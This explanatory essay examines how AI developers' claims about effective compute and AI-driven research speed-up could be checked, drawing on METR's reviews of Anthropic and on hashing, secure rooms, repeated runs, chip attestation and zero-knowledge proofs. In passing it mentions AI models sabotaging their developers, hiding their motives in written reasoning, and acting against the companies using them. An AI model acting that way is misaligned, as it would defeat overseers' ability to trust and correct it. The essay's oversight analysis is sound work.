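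Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes disclosing where the company stands without revealing its methods. It suggests three public measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides up its compute. The third would show how much compute goes to each kind of work, but not how efficient a training run is.

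### Which records give the recipe away?

Companies often treat everything about training as equally sensitive, but a rival would learn very different amounts from different records:

| Record | What a rival would learn | How much of the recipe it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a private test | Whether the company is improving | Almost none |
| Floor for that test | How predictable the test text is | Almost none |
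| Total raw compute | How much the company spent on the run | Very little |
| Fitted curve without settings | How well the recipe scales | Little |
| Active parameters and training tokens | How the company divides its compute | Some |
| Named improvements with their multipliers | Which ideas are worth trying | A great deal |
| Failed experiments | Which ideas to avoid | A great deal |
| Code, settings and data | Everything needed to copy the model | All of it |

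A rival that sees a fitted curve without its settings learns what the company has achieved but not how. If the rival's own recipe has an exponent of 0.07 and the company's has 0.09, the rival learns that a better-scaling recipe exists and might spend more on looking for one. It still doesn't know whether the difference comes from the architecture, the data or how the company adjusts its settings as models grow.

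A list naming the improvements is far more dangerous to publish, even though it might fit on one page. A company that has tested 200 ideas and kept 12 would save its rivals most of the testing by naming the 12.

Disclosures that look harmless separately can also reveal more when combined. Nesov needed only Anthropic's ceiling on raw compute to revise several of his guesses about Claude Opus 4. A rival with its own frontier models to compare against could draw sharper conclusions. Publishing loss, raw compute and the full reference curve together would reveal the company's current compute multiplier.

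To check a testing trigger, outsiders still need the floor for the test text and the exponent of the reference curve. Withholding these two numbers seems hard to justify on commercial grounds. Neither would help a rival much, because the floor describes the text and the exponent describes an old recipe. The companies may not trust their own estimates enough to publish them.

Some developers could publish the whole reference recipe without helping their rivals much. Magic's V2 dates from late 2024, and by Magic's own figures the recipe behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model anyone can download, is 5.6 times as efficient as V2. V2 might still contain an idea that others have missed, but a rival who switched to the whole recipe would train less efficiently than before.

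An older recipe from a leading developer would be a greater loss. Companies rarely start over, so most of the data filters and settings in a 2024 recipe may still be in use in 2026. An auditor can measure effective compute with the reference recipe and the new model's score, without seeing most of the new recipe. But checking for leaked test material and unfair tuning also requires the new recipe's data and tuning records. Someone who has seen both recipes can find the multipliers by comparing them line by line.

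## Can the claim be checked in confidence?

A developer can show its evidence to an evaluator who agrees to keep it secret and publish only conclusions. Anthropic shared effective compute estimates with METR this way in 2025. In 2026 it gave METR much deeper access to study a related question, how much faster Anthropic's AI research had become. In both cases readers had to rely on METR's judgement. Some technical methods could reduce that reliance, though most are untested on this kind of claim.

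### The estimates METR saw in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the models themselves that could help cause a catastrophe. The argument relied partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To support this, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the rise in effective compute from one model to the other, but left the figure out of the public version.

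When METR asked how Anthropic had calculated the rise, Anthropic first shared a little about its method, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic later explained how it estimated compute multipliers, and whether Opus 4's final score on a software benchmark fitted predictions from early in the model's reinforcement learning. METR still could not directly verify the estimates. It agreed that Anthropic should keep them private, but said the only redactions that mattered to its assessment were these estimates and some details about Opus 4.1.

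METR had also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the models. To check for misrepresentation, it wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

METR's questions did expose one mistake. Anthropic had told METR that training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning, which matters because such pressure can teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Follow-up questions could expose an honest mistake in an effective compute estimate in the same way, but they would be much less likely to expose a false figure that the company had prepared to defend.

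### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its second and larger investigation, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing research. METR needed much of the evidence that an audit of an effective compute figure would require, though it did not conduct such an audit.

METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says it received metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews.

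*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

Using the AECI, Anthropic's capability index, for its main measurement, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

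METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which leaves better methods, in pretraining or later, as the likely source.

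Even with this access, converting the speed-up into effective compute gives a wide range of estimates. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho and colleagues assume, and effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, as in Anthropic's policy illustration. A year at 1.9 times the normal pace would then bring 65-fold growth, with a 95% interval of 27-fold to 470-fold. Under the old fourfold trigger, Anthropic would have had to test about every four months at the central estimate, compared with every seven or eight months in a normal year.

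### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

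METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The difference between what METR saw and what the public got was roughly this:

| Evidence | What the public got |
|---|---|
| Capability scores, including internal models | The trend and its margin of error |
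| Key intermediate measures | A statement that METR had seen them |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | A statement that METR had seen them |
| Possible bottlenecks | METR's conclusion, without the details |
| Forecasts for a future model | A statement that METR had seen them |

The third row matters most for effective compute because a compute multiplier is itself an estimate of algorithmic progress. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic let METR see evidence of this kind but did not let it publish the figures.

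METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. Another expert might have estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or 2.5 times from the same data. Even a reader who fully trusts METR's honesty cannot judge how reasonable its interpretation was.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had described this problem six weeks earlier in a personal post, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outside scientists generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions, and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Otherwise outsiders can't tell a good investigation from a poor one, and a company can more easily hire an evaluator who will go easy on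 it. She concedes that companies will need to redact some material to protect their intellectual property.

### Just under two

METR's access let it correct one public impression. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR also read the private version of the report.

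According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

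Both descriptions are accurate, and the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. If 1.97 were the overall pace of progress, Anthropic's ninefold gain in a year would become a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold at exactly double the pace. But the wording matters because a doubling is one way to reach the policy's threshold for AI that automates research. A reader of the public version might reasonably have thought that Anthropic was safely below that threshold.

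In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic didn't stop METR from publishing this disagreement. Outsiders still can't recalculate the 1.97 because the figures behind it remain private.

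### A fingerprint of the reference recipe

Technical methods could give an evaluator, and sometimes the public, firmer evidence than a company's word. The simplest is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. An algorithm such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same string.

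A developer would collect the reference recipe's code, settings and data, the test set, and the rule for fitting the curve, then publish a single fingerprint of them all. Two years later it would show an auditor the files. If the auditor calculated the same fingerprint, the files could not have changed since it was published. If the developer had made that fingerprint by combining separate fingerprints of each file, it could also prove that one file belonged to the collection without showing the others.

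Publishing the fingerprint gives rivals nothing they can use, as long as the developer first adds a long random number to each file. Without the random number, a rival who suspected what a one-line secret was could fingerprint its guesses until one matched.

Fingerprinting training data is mature technology and takes very little computing. At about four bytes a token, DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would come to roughly 60 terabytes. A single processor core working at a gigabyte a second would fingerprint them in about 17 hours, and a company could spread the work over many cores.

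A fingerprint can't prove anything about the time before its publication, so one published today wouldn't prove that a recipe dates from 2024. It also doesn't show that the developer trained any models with the recipe. A developer could also fingerprint five recipes and later reveal only the one that gave the lowest rise in effective compute. To prevent this, a policy could name one fingerprint as the official reference and require a public explanation for any change.

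### Reading the files in a secure room

In US patent cases, companies often let the other side's experts read source code on a computer with no network connection and limit how much they can print. A developer could let an auditor examine its recipe, scaling runs and job logs in the same way. The files would stay on site, and the auditor would take away agreed notes and calculations.

Keeping confidential material in a secure room protects the developer if the auditor has weak security. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A secure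 room can't stop an auditor from remembering a one-line equation, so the developer has to rely on legal duties of confidentiality to protect it.

A room like this needs no new technology. It mainly takes experts' time, and the developer needs staff to find records and answer questions. How much the auditor learns depends on whether the files are complete and genuine. Inspectors had trouble with this at a British centre set up in 2010 to check equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. They could read the source code, but in 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that they still couldn't confirm it was the code running in British networks. An auditor of effective compute would similarly struggle to link a recipe on the screen to the models that supposedly came from it.

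### Repeating runs on the developer's machines

The auditor can test that link by retraining a model. If the run uses the developer's own chips, the training data stays where it is. The developer would first publish fingerprints of every scaling run, and the auditor would then choose which ones to repeat, so the developer couldn't prepare only the runs it expected the auditor to pick.

The auditor can repeat short sections of a larger run. Training software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. The auditor trains the model from one checkpoint to the next and compares the result with the saved copy. Jia and colleagues proposed a version of this, called proof-of-learning, in 2021.

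Suppose a reference run of 10^22 FLOP has 100 sections and the developer faked 30 of them. An auditor who repeats five sections at random has an 84% chance of hitting at least one fake. If the developer had faked only one section, the chance would be 5%. At Magic's prices, the whole run would cost about $30,000, so repeating five sections would cost about $1,500.

An honest repeat usually ends close to the saved checkpoint without matching it, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The auditor therefore has to allow a margin, which a cheat can exploit. In 2022 Fang and colleagues, including some of the researchers behind proof-of-learning, showed that existing versions of the check were vulnerable to forgery. Software that fixes the order of the arithmetic makes exact matches possible but usually slows training.

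The developer also controls the machines the auditor uses, so it could alter the software to show whatever the auditor expects. An auditor could bring their own server for the smallest runs, which need only eight chips and a few hours. For much larger runs, they would have to rely on the cloud provider or on the chips themselves.

### Attestation by the chips

Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, can produce a signed statement about their own state, a process called attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When the machine starts, the hardware takes fingerprints of the software it has loaded and signs them with the key, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's records. In a protected mode, the machine also shields the program and its data from the rest of the computer.

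The developer and auditor would agree on a program that trains a reference model, scores it and signs the result together with fingerprints of the recipe and data. Without needing to see the data, the auditor would learn that genuine chips had run the agreed program on the fingerprinted files and produced a loss of, say, 2.32.

Nvidia already sells chips that support attestation, so a company could try it on a small scaling run that fits on one server. Attesting a run across thousands of chips is much harder, because every chip and every connection between chips needs protection.

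Attestation is weakest against the owner of the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected processors and could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's chips. The attack needs physical access to the server, which a developer with its own data centre always has. An auditor would therefore need cameras, seals or a neutral site as well as attestation.

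### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs or requiring the auditor to trust any chip. The developer converts every step of the calculation into equations and publishes fingerprints of the hidden numbers. The auditor, or a program acting for them, then checks the equations at random points. A false calculation would fail at almost any point, so its chance of passing is negligible.

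In principle, a developer could prove this statement without revealing anything else about the recipe: "The recipe with this fingerprint, trained on the data with that fingerprint, gives a model with a loss of 2.32 on the agreed test."

The obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues published Kaizen, a system that can prove a whole training run. Their largest test was an image model with 10 million parameters that learned from 16 pictures at a time. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing it took 15 minutes for each training step. By a rough count, each step involves 1.5 × 10^10 operations. At that speed, proving a language-model run of 10^20 FLOP would take about 190,000 years on the same machine, or 190 years with a system a thousand times faster.

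Proving a score takes far less computation than proving a training run. The zkLLM system, also from 2024, could prove one pass of about 2,000 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Proving the loss on a million tokens would take about 500 passes, or five days. A developer could use such a proof to show that a model with a certain fingerprint had the loss the developer reported, even if the test text was private.

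The final step takes even less computation, because calculating the rise in effective compute from two losses, a floor and an exponent needs only a handful of operations. A developer could prove today that the rise was below 4x without revealing any of the four numbers, but the proof would confirm only the arithmetic, not that the losses were accurate.

### Honest proofs of a bad baseline

Suppose a developer tries to lower its reported rise in effective compute, so that a test doesn't fall due. The table shows which of its tricks each method would catch:

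| Method | Recipe changed after its stated date | Invented losses | Better run left out | Poorly tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Yes, if published in time | No | No | No |
| Secure room | Perhaps, from old records | Perhaps | Only if the job logs are complete | Perhaps, from the tuning records |
| Repeated runs | Only with a fingerprint | Yes, for the runs repeated | No | Only if the auditor also retunes |
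| Attestation | Only with a fingerprint | Yes | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Only with a fingerprint | Yes | No | No |

Even the strongest cryptography does not help with the last two columns, because a proof covers only the calculation the developer chose to submit. A developer with poorly tuned small reference runs could fingerprint the recipe, attest every run and provide a valid proof of every calculation, yet still skip a test that was due.

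Proving that no other run exists is harder than proving that a run took place. A reference run of 10^20 FLOP takes about 70 chip-hours. A company with 100,000 H100s has about 876 million chip-hours a year, so the run would use about one part in 12 million of that. The company could also rent eight chips elsewhere for about nine hours. An inspector who accounted for 99.9% of the company's computing could easily miss the run.

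Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering clinical trials before they start, so they can't quietly drop the ones with unwelcome results. A developer could likewise publish fingerprints of its planned scaling runs and commit to using every run. That would stop it from choosing among the registered runs afterwards, though it could still practise in secret first and register the plan it liked best.

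### Evaluators inside the company

Judging whether a baseline is fair requires people who know how the company works. If the pretraining team measures its progress against a different recipe from the one in the safety report, an evaluator working in the company's office might hear about it, but no fingerprint would reveal it.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment. On October 15, while METR's assessment was still under way, the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators will see material the company can't publish, and will share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had begun talks with organisations including Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

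EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices and that the company can still require some redactions. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says that their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

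That is an improvement on earlier terms. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report for METR, Anthropic could have blocked the whole review. It did not remove a word. The terms and results of METR's reviews have varied a good deal:

| Published | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic removed |
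|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on sabotage | The unredacted report, written answers and interviews | Review before publication | Nothing from METR's text, though its own checklist answers stayed private |
| October 2026, on misalignment | The internal report only | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| November 2026, on the speed of research | Extensive internal data | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

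Anthropic used its rights most heavily when METR had the deepest access. This makes sense, since a review based on little confidential data has little to redact, but it means deeper access may not give the public much more evidence. The subject of the review matters too, because studying how agents behave requires much less detail about training recipes than studying how fast the recipes improve. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, examined whether AI agents might act against the companies using them. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

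Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the 2026 assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's admission that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which it needs to do its work even when it takes no payment.

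METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected in particular to the weight Anthropic gave to a survey of how people used its models, citing the small sample and the framing of the questions. This counts in METR's favour. Readers would still know more if a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, examined the same private evidence and made its own estimate.

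Governments could also demand to see METR's full report. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz backed the idea. Legislators could then read the report without Anthropic having to publish it, but they would need their own technical advisers to judge whether a baseline was fair.
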